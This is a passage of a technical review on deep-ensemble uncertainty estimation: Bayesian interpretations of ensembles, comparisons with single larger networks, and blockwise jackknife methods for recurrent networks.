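A larger NVIDIA study, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results for networks trained to predict air pressure and friction over the surface of a car. All the training cars were fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The test cars included notchbacks, which have a similar shape, and estates, which have a much blunter rear. The study compared an ensemble of five networks with Monte Carlo dropout and with a network whose last layer is a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty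 grows with distance from the training examples.

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals, fastbacks, uncorrected | Same, estates, after rescaling | NLL, estates, after rescaling | AUROC, estates against fastbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process layer | 90.0% | 91.1% | 1.337 | 0.719 |
| MC dropout | 51.1% | 92.9% | 1.416 | 0.650 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 68.1% | 94.7% | 1.473 | 0.883 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The rescaling multiplied each method's standard deviations by constants fitted on 100 separate fastbacks. For the ensemble, these constants ranged from 2.6 to 3.4, so its raw intervals were far too narrow. After rescaling, the ensemble's intervals stayed closer to the right coverage on estates than those of the other two methods. Its uncertainties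 were also the best at distinguishing estates from familiar cases. No method's uncertainties reliably distinguished notchbacks from fastbacks.

The Gaussian process had the best NLL throughout and was better at locating the largest errors on a given car. Its good raw coverage came mainly from a separate output for leftover error, since its epistemic part made up only about a tenth of its total standard deviation. The 2017 recipe includes such an output, but the ensembles in this study and Chavare's did not. Both studies are therefore better evidence about using spread alone as the uncertainty, which the 2017 paper had already warned against, than about the full method. All three methods raised their uncertainty too little on body types with larger errors. The ensemble's pressure error was 35% higher on estates than on fastbacks, but its stated uncertainty was only 11% higher, a mismatch that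 multiplying every uncertainty by the same constant cannot correct.

On image classification, the methods that now beat a plain ensemble tend to be ensembles themselves. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) criticize plain ensembles because their members are trained identically and differ only through the randomness of training. Each member of their ensemble, CreDRO, learns from a different share of the hardest examples in every batch, from the hardest half to the whole batch, which is meant to imitate different degrees of distribution shift. CreDRO also measures disagreement differently, by taking the range between the members' lowest and highest probabilities for each class and computing how much the entropy could vary within those ranges.

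Wang and colleagues trained 20 networks per ensemble on CIFAR-10 and tested how well the uncertainty separated its images from those of five other collections. CreDRO had the highest AUROC on all five, including 97.4% against 94.8% for a plain ensemble on house numbers, and 92.7% against 90.0% on photographs of places. Even with five members, CreDRO beat the plain ensemble of 20 on every collection. Applying the same kind of probability ranges to a plain ensemble, without new training, raised its score on places to 91.6%, which accounts for 1.6 points of CreDRO's 2.7-point gain there. A Bayesian method in the same comparison scored 88.5% on places, below the plain ensemble. CreDRO still requires a complete training run for each member, and with five members, training took about 5% longer than for a plain ensemble.

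## The case that a deep ensemble is approximate Bayesian inference

Deep ensembles beat dropout and variational inference in many of these tests, perhaps because those two methods are poor approximations of exact Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) regard a deep ensemble as a form of Bayesian inference, and often a better one than the standard Bayesian methods. They reject Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' description of the ensemble as non-Bayesian.

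### An average that resembles an integral

If one could draw M parameter settings at random from the posterior, a plain average over their predictions would estimate the Bayesian integral:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m), \qquad \theta_m \sim p(\theta \mid D).$$

The sum on the right is also the ensemble's formula, but an ensemble gets its θ_m from training, not from random draws.

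Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, set out assumptions that connect the two. The noise is Gaussian, as in the 2017 recipe, and the prior on each parameter is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The negative logarithm of the posterior is then

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

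The sum is the recipe's training loss, and the term with λ is weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. Training with weight decay therefore moves the parameters towards a peak of the posterior, and each ensemble member stops at a local peak. Replacing the posterior with M equal spikes at those peaks gives exactly the 2017 formulas for the mean and variance.

Hoffmann and Elster call this replacement crude. A spike leaves out the true posterior's width around each peak, so the ensemble's epistemic variance comes out too small. They correct this after training by putting a Gaussian around each member's last-layer weights, which adds a term to the epistemic variance. The correction hardly changes the total variance when noise dominates, but it matters for judging how well the network has learned the underlying curve.

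### Several solutions or one explored closely

Wilson and Izmailov point out that the aim is to compute the forecast, which doesn't require an accurate picture of the posterior. Two parameter settings that give the same predictions are redundant in the average. They argue that predictions vary little within one basin, the region around a single solution, but a lot between basins. With a limited number of networks, it is then better to sample several basins than to sample one densely.

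Suppose the posterior has two equally probable basins, and networks in one give "yes" a probability of 0.9 while networks in the other give it 0.3. The correct forecast is the average, 0.6. Averaging one network from each basin gives this forecast, but averaging a thousand networks from the first basin still gives 0.9. The argument for deep ensembles depends on random starts reaching basins with different predictions, as Fort and colleagues found they do.

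One objection is that ensembles and Bayesian averages serve different purposes. Some ensemble methods combine models to express something that no single model can. A Bayesian average is based on the assumption that one parameter setting is right but the data haven't yet identified it, so the average narrows to a single answer as data accumulate. Wilson and Izmailov reply that a deep ensemble narrows in the same way, because its members are repeated fits of one architecture.

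One test of the argument used a regression problem small enough to solve almost exactly. Between clusters of training points, 50 independently trained networks gave uncertainty similar to the true Bayesian answer, while variational inference was extremely overconfident. Adding networks quickly brought the ensemble closer to that answer, but drawing more samples from the variational approximation made almost no difference because they all came from one basin.

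Their own method, MultiSWAG, fits a Gaussian around each of several independent solutions and samples 20 networks from each. On heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images, it had a clearly lower NLL than a plain ensemble with the same number of training runs, though each prediction took 20 times as many passes. The width that Hoffmann and Elster wanted to restore therefore seems to help in practice.

### Fifty networks against a near-exact posterior

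The best check on larger networks uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the parameters as the position of a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior and records the position at intervals. If it runs for long enough, the recorded positions are draws from the true posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a 20-layer image classifier, using 512 of Google's AI chips. Drawing their 720 samples for CIFAR-10 took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. They offer HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not as a practical tool.

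Two measures show how closely each method's predictions match HMC's. Agreement is the share of test images for which the method and HMC rank the same class first. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so 0 means identical predictions. In the table, SGLD and SGHMC are samplers that estimate gradients from small batches of data and need less computation than HMC. The HMC row compares one HMC run with the other two.

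| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
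| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |

On ordinary images, the ensemble closes 71% of the gap in agreement between a single network and HMC, against 38% for variational inference. For total variation, the figures are 65% and 47%. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble also beats SGLD and SGHMC on total variation for these images, but in their own figures both methods do better than the ensemble. The results support calling an ensemble closer to the Bayesian answer than variational inference, but not closer than every method labelled Bayesian. The ensemble also had 50 networks, ten times the usual number.

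Although HMC approximates the posterior more closely than the ensemble does, its predictions were not always better. It was the most accurate method on ordinary images, but on corrupted ones its accuracy was six points below the ensemble's and slightly below a single network's. This suggests that the ensemble's advantage under shift did not come from approximating the posterior.

The experiment also complicates the argument about basins. A single long HMC run produced predictions nearly as varied as several runs did, so the posterior seems to contain connected regions where networks make very different predictions. Separate starts may find that variety with little compute, but they aren't the only way to find it. Variational inference may be weak because it fits one simple Gaussian, not because it stays in one region.

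Izmailov and colleagues also tested a network with an LSTM layer on film reviews. HMC had better accuracy and likelihood than the ensemble there too, but by their step counts it took about 33 million gradient calculations over the full training set. They measured agreement with HMC only for the image classifier.

### What the plain recipe leaves out

The reply to Wilson and Izmailov is that the recipe states no prior and doesn't weight its members by posterior probability. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, make this precise. They consider the problem of choosing a whole distribution Q over parameters to minimise

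$$L(Q) = \int \ell(\theta)\, dQ(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(Q, P),$$

where ℓ is the training loss, P is a prior and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. If ℓ is the NLL summed over the training data and λ = 1, the solution is the Bayesian posterior. Standard variational inference keeps both terms but restricts Q to a simple family, usually Gaussians. A deep ensemble leaves Q unrestricted but sets λ to zero, so each member just descends the loss from its own starting point. Adding weight decay restores the part of KL that involves the prior, but not the part that rewards Q for spreading out.

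Wild and colleagues then prove where such an ensemble ends up. They assume training in infinitely small steps, a countable set of local minima m_i, and some technical conditions on the loss. As training time grows, each member's distribution tends to

$$Q_\infty = \sum_i Q_0(\Theta_i)\, \delta_{m_i},$$

where Θ_i is the set of starting points that lead to m_i, Q₀ is the distribution of random starts, and δ is a spike. The weight of each solution is the chance of starting in its basin, which has no necessary connection to its posterior probability.

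Suppose one solution has 90% of the posterior probability and assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9, while another has the remaining 10% and assigns it 0.2. The Bayesian forecast is 0.83. If 60% of random starts lead to the second solution and the rest to the first, the ensemble's forecast approaches 0.48 as members are added. Wild and colleagues conclude that the method is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word."

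Wild and colleagues show that, in theory, including the prior and adding the right amount of random noise to every training step makes each member converge to the posterior given unlimited time. In practice, neither the noisy ensemble nor a version with added repulsion reliably beat the plain one on eight regression datasets. They explain this with a toy loss that has 2,000 minima. Of 20 members, 16 ended up alone in a minimum, and they settled in almost the same places under all three methods. Noise moved them around within a minimum but didn't move them to another one in any realistic time.

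### Anchors and repulsion

A cheaper modification gives each member its own prior draw. In the anchored ensemble of Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, member j trains on

$$\text{Loss}_j = \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - \hat y_j\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_{\text{prior},i}^2}\,(\theta_{j,i} - a_{j,i})^2,$$

where σ_ε² is the noise variance and the anchor a_j is a random draw from the prior. Ordinary weight decay pulls every member towards zero and so makes them more alike. Here each member is pulled towards a different point, and stays near it wherever the data have nothing to say.

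Take one parameter whose prior variance is 1, and suppose the data alone would pin it down with variance 1. The posterior variance is then 1/2. Each member settles halfway between the data's estimate and its anchor, so anchors with variance 1 produce members with variance 1/4, half the right amount. Anchors with variance 2 would be exactly right. Pearce and colleagues prove the general version for Gaussian priors and likelihoods, where the anchors need covariance

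$$\Sigma_{\text{anchor}} = \Sigma_{\text{prior}} + \Sigma_{\text{prior}}\,\Sigma_{\text{like}}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\text{prior}}.$$

The matrix Σ_like, which describes how tightly the data constrain the parameters, is unknown for real networks. The practical method leaves out the second term, which gives the right mean but usually too little variance. The method is exact for parameters that the data don't constrain at all and for perfectly correlated ones. Pearce and colleagues argue that neural networks contain both kinds.

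Anchored ensembles did best where the data had little noise, with an NLL of 0.96 on the energy data against 1.38 for the 2017 recipe, and 0.37 against 1.18 on the yacht data. On the noisy song data they did worse (3.60 against 3.35), probably because they used one noise level for all inputs.

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, instead make the members push each other apart. With step size ε, each update is

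$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \epsilon\left(\nabla_{\theta_i} \log p(\theta_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_i} k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}{\sum_j k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}\right),$$

where the kernel k is large when two members are close together. The first term improves the fit, and the second moves a member away from its neighbours. The fraction estimates the slope of the members' own density, and with that correction the ensemble as a whole flows towards the posterior. The estimate becomes exact only as the number of members goes to infinity, so the guarantee doesn't cover an ensemble of five.

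Networks with distant parameters can still make the same predictions, so D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried repulsion between predictions. In networks trained on pictures of clothing, this raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.958 to 0.971. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the plain ensemble's entropy was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.791 to 0.795 for repulsion between predictions. Repulsion also requires members to exchange information during training, whereas anchored members can train on separate machines.

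### A prior chosen after seeing the data

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, claim that the plain recipe needs no addition. Empirical Bayes learns the prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. Their version picks the prior π that gives the data the highest average probability,

$$p_\pi(D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\big[p(D \mid \theta)\big].$$

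The marginal likelihood is the average, over the prior, of the probability that each parameter setting gives the training data. An average can't exceed its largest element, so the prior that maximizes the marginal likelihood puts all its weight on the settings that fit the data as well as possible. Those settings all give the data the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies every prior weight by the same number and the posterior equals the prior. If the M members are such settings, the equal-weight average of their predictions is an exact Bayesian forecast under a prior that weights them equally.

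The proof assumes that a best fit exists and gives the data positive probability, that the prior can be any distribution, and that the family of approximate posteriors contains the true one. Applying it to an ensemble also requires every member to reach the global best fit. The result does not contradict Wild and colleagues, who fix the prior in advance and allow members to stop in worse minima.

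Even a small difference in average NLL violates the requirement of equal fit. With 10,000 training examples, a member whose average NLL is 0.001 lower than the others' assigns the data e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the probability that they do. If the prior weights are equal, that member would get nearly all the posterior weight under Bayes' rule, and the ensemble's spread would almost disappear.

A single best-fitting network also satisfies the theorem, since a prior that puts all its probability on that network's parameters is equally optimal. That network would count as exactly Bayesian while having no epistemic uncertainty, so the theorem doesn't explain why five networks are better than one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't identify which of the optimal priors gives the best uncertainty, and that such priors may be too strong because they "trivialize Bayesian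 inference."

### What depends on the label

Papers still differ on whether they call deep ensembles Bayesian. Gillis and Trappenberg list deep ensembles separately from Bayesian networks but describe anchored ensembles as approximately Bayesian. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls ordinary deep ensembles, without anchoring, an "implicit approximation to Bayesian model averaging."

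Whether a deep ensemble counts as Bayesian affects which guarantees one may claim for it. Exact Bayesian 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time on average, provided that the truth is drawn from the prior and the noise model is right. A plain ensemble lacks even this conditional guarantee, and the anchored and repulsive versions approach it only under their own assumptions. The coverage that Alaa and van der Schaar want at every time step should hold without trusting a prior, so calling an ensemble Bayesian would not provide it.

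Whether ensembles are labeled Bayesian also affects how to interpret their wins over dropout and variational inference. If ensembles are non-Bayesian, these wins count against Bayesian methods. On Wilson and Izmailov's view, ensembles won because they approximate the Bayesian average better. Reclassifying ensembles would move the strongest non-Bayesian competitor into the Bayesian baselines, so neither label justifies leaving them out of an experiment.

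## The case that one larger network does as well

The computation used to train five networks could instead train a single larger one. Ovadia and colleagues' check with doubled filters did not settle whether such a network would match the ensemble. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) addressed this question directly in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*. They accept that an ensemble beats its own members, but doubt that it offers anything a single network of equal accuracy lacks.

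### Disagreement at a fixed level of doubt

Ensembles become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and the usual explanation is that their members disagree more there. To test this, Abe and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a set of class probabilities by U(p) = 1 − Σ p_c², which is zero when one class has all the probability. Like the entropy of an ensemble's average forecast p̄, this measure splits into two parts:

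$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{members' own uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_c \mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,c})}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Four members that give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have an average uncertainty of 0.18 and a disagreement of 0.32, for a total of 0.5.

If disagreement between members indicates unfamiliar images separately from the members' own uncertainty, it should be higher on those images even when that uncertainty is the same. Abe and colleagues trained five copies of each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and five of each of three on ImageNet. Their unfamiliar images came from newly collected versions of both test sets, from CINIC-10 (the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, with ImageNet pictures) and from artificially corrupted pictures. Disagreement was higher on the unfamiliar images overall, but among images with the same average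 member uncertainty, it was nearly identical on familiar and unfamiliar ones. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

Once we know how uncertain the ensemble members are, their disagreement adds almost no information about whether an image is unfamiliar. Abe and colleagues show that the variance from exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, does rise on unfamiliar inputs after a similar control for uncertainty. They conclude that ensemble members are not true draws from a posterior.

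One limitation of the design is that the quantity it holds fixed, the average uncertainty of five networks, takes five networks to compute. A single network gives only a noisier estimate of it.

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of the same type, image by image. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. For this score, an ensemble's improvement over its average member exactly equals the members' disagreement. The ensemble and the wider network both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on its newly collected version. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 across the CIFAR-10 images and 0.76 across the new ones, about as high as between two ensembles or two single networks of matched performance. Ensembling and widening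 therefore helped on mostly the same images. An ensemble of VGG-11 networks, an older design, gave similar results.

### Accuracy under shift

The other test concerns robustness. Among single networks, plotting accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on ordinary test images gives nearly a straight line. Researchers call a model effectively robust if it lies above that line. Suppose the line predicts 85% accuracy on shifted images for a network with 95% on ordinary ones. An ensemble with 95% accuracy on ordinary images would be effectively robust if it reached 88% on shifted images, but not if it reached only 85%.

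Abe and colleagues drew this line using 137 CIFAR-10 networks from 32 architectures and 78 ImageNet networks, then added ensembles of four, which fell on the same line. Separate lines fitted to single networks and to ensembles had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Even ensembles that mixed architectures stayed on the line. The relation was less linear for NLL and the Brier score, but ensembles were still indistinguishable from single networks. Under shift, ensembles were no better calibrated than single networks that matched their calibration on ordinary images.

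These findings are consistent with the earlier benchmarks, which compared ensembles with single networks the size of one member. But they change how to interpret the ensemble's lead under shift. It looks like the lead any better classifier would have, so a stronger single network should have it too. Abe and colleagues concede that training such a network is "not always straightforward."

### Averaging very large models

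A theoretical argument for the same conclusion comes from Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They study random-feature regression, a simplified neural network in which only the last layer learns:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \theta_i\, \phi(\omega_i, x).$$

The ω_i are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the weights θ_i on the D features φ(ω_i, x). With more features than training examples, many choices of θ fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. Dern and colleagues prove that an infinite ensemble of such models makes the same prediction at every input as one model with infinitely many features.

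A finite model's expected squared error is the error B of that common limit plus a variance V from its particular random features. Averaging M such models reduces the total to B + V/M. Giving one model M times as many features also divides its variance by roughly M, so its error is about B + V/M as well. For a fixed total number of parameters, the error therefore barely depends on how many models they are divided among.

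The proof assumes that all members train on the same data, that there are more features than examples, and that the feature distribution has no very heavy tails. It also assumes no ridge penalty (a penalty on squared weights), though for a small penalty λ the two limits differ by at most a constant times λ. With fewer features than examples, the equivalence no longer holds, because averaging itself then acts as a penalty. Dern and colleagues also trained ordinary three-layer networks on 12,000 housing records, and ensembles had about the same error as single networks of the same total size.

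Small recurrent networks trained on long series may fall outside these assumptions. An LSTM with 32 units and one input variable has about 4,400 parameters, while a year of hourly readings supplies 8,760 values to predict. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of targets is only a rough test of the condition, but by that test this network has too few parameters.

The theorem also implies that disagreement among members measures how sensitive the prediction is to model capacity, not to missing data. The members' average is the infinitely large model, so their variance is the expected squared change in the prediction when one model grows to that size. For Gaussian features, this variance is also proportional to a standard Bayesian variance, but the two differed substantially in a small test with features from an ordinary ReLU network.

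Using a Gaussian approximation for the features, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) prove in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* that one large model always beats an ensemble with the same total number of features when both use the best possible ridge penalty. In their experiments, ensembles have near-optimal error over a wider range of penalties, so a badly chosen penalty does less harm. They also note that any exception among deep networks with well-tuned penalties would probably come from feature learning, because real networks adjust φ during training and random-feature models do not.

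### Why disagreement shrinks as members grow

If large networks behave like averages of smaller ones, an ensemble of them should show little disagreement. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with a case where this must happen, an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Each member's forecast is the average of its networks' forecasts, and disagreement is measured between these averages. If individual networks' predictions vary independently with variance σ², the average of K networks has variance σ²/K, so a variance of 2 between networks becomes 0.125 between averages of 16.

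In Kirsch's demonstration, ten sub-ensembles are trained on four points from a noisy sine curve. As each grows from 1 to 64 networks, disagreement between the sub-ensembles fades, even in the gaps where there are no data, although the added networks provide no new information about the data. The networks inside each sub-ensemble still disagree, but averaging their predictions hides it.

Kirsch suspects that the same thing happens inside a wide network. Each unit sums signals from many units in the layer below, and image classifiers often average their features over all positions. If a wide layer contains many partly independent ways of solving the task, its output resembles an average over them. Two wide networks can then make very similar predictions even if their internal parts disagree.

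On handwritten digits, ten-member ensembles showed less mutual information as the members got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then used masks to cut ten different sub-networks out of one wide network, and their disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks. As Kirsch says, this fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The wider ensembles disagreed less but were slightly better at telling pictures of clothing from digits, because detection depends on how inputs rank by disagreement, not on its absolute level.

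In language models, the spread among ensemble members shrinks slowly as the models grow. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured spread as the amount by which averaging lowers the loss, across 72 comparisons of public models and 35 settings of their own small ones. It fell as N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in size therefore removes 17% to 37% of the spread. If a larger network worked like an average of independent parts, with the number of parts proportional to N, the same increase would remove 90%. The loss that averaging could not remove fell faster than the spread, by 32% to 53% for a tenfold increase. By their estimate, disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of larger models' remaining error.

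### Comparisons at equal cost

Abe and colleagues matched their ensemble and their larger network on score but not on compute. Dern and colleagues describe the larger network as four times as wide as one ensemble member. Parameters grow roughly with the square of the width, so it would have about four times as many as the whole ensemble. The result therefore shows that one network can do as well as an ensemble, but not that it can do so with the same compute.

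Most recent comparisons on a fixed budget use language models, whose loss is the NLL per token (a word or part of one). Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited the training text to 200 million tokens and allowed as many passes through it as helped. With carefully tuned weight decay, the loss of a single model fell towards a limit of 3.43 as its size grew. The loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models fell towards 3.34 as members were added, or 3.27 with settings chosen for the ensemble. Three members were enough to beat 3.43. These limits are extrapolations, but the estimates varied by no more than 0.02 between random seeds.

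In the random-feature theory, no ensemble can beat an infinitely large, well-tuned single model. These ensembles appear to beat one, which suggests that the theory leaves out something important about real networks. Kim and colleagues suggest that the missing factor is feature learning. One network tends to learn some of the useful patterns in the data, and independently trained networks learn different ones.

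In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) compared ensembles with larger single models at equal training compute. On 100 million tokens, an ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model with twice the width and four times the parameters. Across several model shapes the advantage was 0.12 to 0.20. They used no weight decay, which may have put the single model at a disadvantage, because Kim and colleagues found that larger models need the most of it. Scoring each side at its best checkpoint would have limited this disadvantage. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) likewise recommend training a population of different models once further passes through fixed data stop helping a single one.

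Ravanbakhsh and colleagues got the opposite result. Most of their ensembles had a higher loss than a single larger model with the same total parameters or training compute. An ensemble does better when averaging its members lowers the loss by more than enlarging one model would. Because the spread among members shrinks slowly as models grow, they predict that ensembles will overtake single models at some larger size, though for ordinary text this is an extrapolation. Some ensembles already do better on specialised text such as chess games and music notation.

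The amount of data probably explains much of the conflict. Kim and Yang and their colleagues reused a small body of text many times, so a larger model had more opportunity to overfit and averaging had more variance to remove. Training on a hospital dataset of a few thousand patients is closer to that situation than to training a language model on mostly new text.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether disagreement is informative about a particular input, which average loss doesn't show. They estimated each model's avoidable error from its distance to a stronger reference model. Among the larger public models, disagreement predicted this error better than a single model's entropy did. This result is in tension with Abe and colleagues' first test, and one likely reason is that language is noisier than image labels. Most photographs have one correct label, so a classifier's entropy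 mostly reflects ignorance, whereas many sentences have several reasonable next words, so a language model's entropy mixes ignorance with noise. Forecasting for patients or electricity demand also involves noise.

For recurrent networks, the nearest comparison is *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks*, by Bruna, Dale and colleagues (2026). An echo state network has random, fixed recurrent connections and learns only its output layer. The task was to identify which of nine speakers was talking from ten time steps of a recorded vowel. At equal total computation, larger groups of small networks did better than smaller groups of large ones. But the networks were not independent, because they received one another's averaged outputs as they ran. They also did not learn their recurrent weights.

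### What a larger network costs and what it hides

The first practical reply to Abe and colleagues is that an ensemble is easier to train on limited hardware. Its members can train on separate machines without exchanging data, while a larger network split across machines has to pass data between them throughout training. Training the larger network on one machine takes more memory. The common optimiser AdamW requires storing four numbers per parameter (the value, its gradient and two running averages), or 16 bytes at 32-bit precision. For Yang and colleagues' model sizes, that is about 1.4 GB for one member and 5.4 GB for the wider model, not counting the intermediate results of each pass. One machine can train the members in turn, so it never needs more memory than one member takes.

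A larger network also needs new settings. When Kim and colleagues went from 300 to 600 million parameters, the best learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.001, the best number of passes over the data fell from 16 to 8, and the best weight decay rose from 1.6 to 3.2. Every trial run in such a search adds to the total compute needed for the single network. Someone with a working small network can build an ensemble by retraining it from new random starts with the same settings, although Kim and colleagues' ensembles did better after some retuning.

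One can also train an ensemble, then train a single network to imitate its average prediction. Kim and colleagues did this with an eight-member ensemble, and a network the size of one member kept 83% of the improvement. This saves computation at prediction time but not in training, and a network trained only on the average doesn't show where the members differed.

That loss matters most for individual cases. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for a case might have output 0.9 after another training run. Researchers who trained 200 LSTMs on hospital records found that the models disagreed in this way about individual patients. Dern and colleagues interpret such disagreement as showing only that the prediction depends on the model's capacity. A doctor would still want to know about that dependence, which one run of one network doesn't reveal.

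### A test for recurrent networks

All of Abe and colleagues' evidence comes from image classification, and an LSTM forecaster differs in its noise, its data and its output at every step. A direct test would compare an LSTM ensemble with a single larger LSTM, using the same training compute for each. An LSTM's work per time step grows roughly with the square of its number of units, so five networks of 100 units need about as much compute as one of 224. The ensemble and the single network would both output a mean and a variance, and both would get the same number of tuning runs. The data should include short hospital records and long hourly series, with a later year or another hospital as the shifted test set. The language-model results depend on model size and on how often training reuses the data, so the test would have to vary both.

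The comparison should use the NLL and coverage at each time step, after rescaling the variances of both the ensemble and the larger network on held-out data. It also needs a version of Abe and colleagues' first test for forecasts. One would group the predictions by the larger network's predicted variance, then check within each group whether the ensemble's spread predicts the size of that network's errors. If it does, the ensemble provides information that the larger network doesn't provide with the same compute. If it doesn't, and the larger network's NLL and coverage are as good as the ensemble's, replacing the ensemble with the larger network in an experiment on recurrent networks would do little harm.

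## The case that retraining is infeasible for recurrent networks on long series

Comparing an LSTM ensemble with one larger LSTM requires training the ensemble. Alaa and van der Schaar, who rank deep ensembles as the strongest non-Bayesian benchmark, doubt that this is feasible for large ensembles, especially on long series. They say ensembles may be feasible for feed-forward networks, which have no hidden state to carry forward, but they give no running time or reference to support their claim about recurrent networks.

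The main text contains a likely reason for the claim that retraining is infeasible. Recurrent networks are usually trained with backpropagation through time, and the computation for one gradient grows in proportion to PT, where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of time steps.

Alaa and van der Schaar also want intervals with a coverage guarantee and a method that works on an already trained network without altering it, neither of which deep ensembles offer. In *Discriminative Jackknife*, a companion paper on feed-forward networks (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020), they expect ensemble intervals to contain the true value too rarely, because ensembles count only how much the predictions vary. This argument overlooks the variance output in the 2017 recipe. For recurrent networks, they propose the blockwise jackknife instead.

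### Deleting data in blocks

The jackknife is an old statistical method that removes one observation from the training data, refits the model, and measures how well it predicts the removed observation. Repeating this for every observation gives out-of-sample errors and shows how much the model depends on individual observations.

In a time series, the remaining data usually contain information about a deleted observation, so a model's error on that observation understates its error on new data. If the temperature was 19 degrees at two o'clock and 21 at four, a model trained on both readings can easily predict the missing one at three. Its error would be larger on a day for which it had no readings. Alaa and van der Schaar therefore delete contiguous blocks.

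They picture the training data as a table with n rows, one per sequence, and T columns, one per time step. A sequence block is a whole row, such as one patient's hospital stay. An interval block is a run of K neighbouring columns, deleted from all the sequences at once. There are ⌊T/K⌋ interval blocks (T/K rounded down). Sequence blocks suit data with many short sequences, as in medicine, and interval blocks suit data with a few long ones, as in finance. The general algorithm deletes row i and interval j together and measures the error where they cross, though they expect most applications to need only one kind of block.

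Formally, each prediction has a weight in the training loss:

$$L(\theta; w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t^{(i)}\, \ell\big(y_t^{(i)}, f_t(x_{1:t}^{(i)};\theta)\big).$$

Here f_t is the network's prediction from the inputs up to step t, and ℓ is the loss on that prediction. Setting a block's weights to zero removes its errors from the loss. For interval blocks, Alaa and van der Schaar also join the remaining pieces of each sequence in their original order. The network then trains on sequences that jump, for example, from Sunday night to Wednesday morning.

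The right K depends on how long the series depends on its past. The β-mixing coefficient β(τ) measures this by comparing the joint distribution of the past and of everything at least τ steps later with what it would be if the two were independent. It is zero when they are independent. The gap at which it reaches zero is called the mixing time, T₀, and K is set to T₀.

### From residuals to an interval

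Write θ̂₋ᵢⱼ for the parameters after refitting without sequence i and interval j. For a time step t inside interval j, the leave-one-block-out residual is

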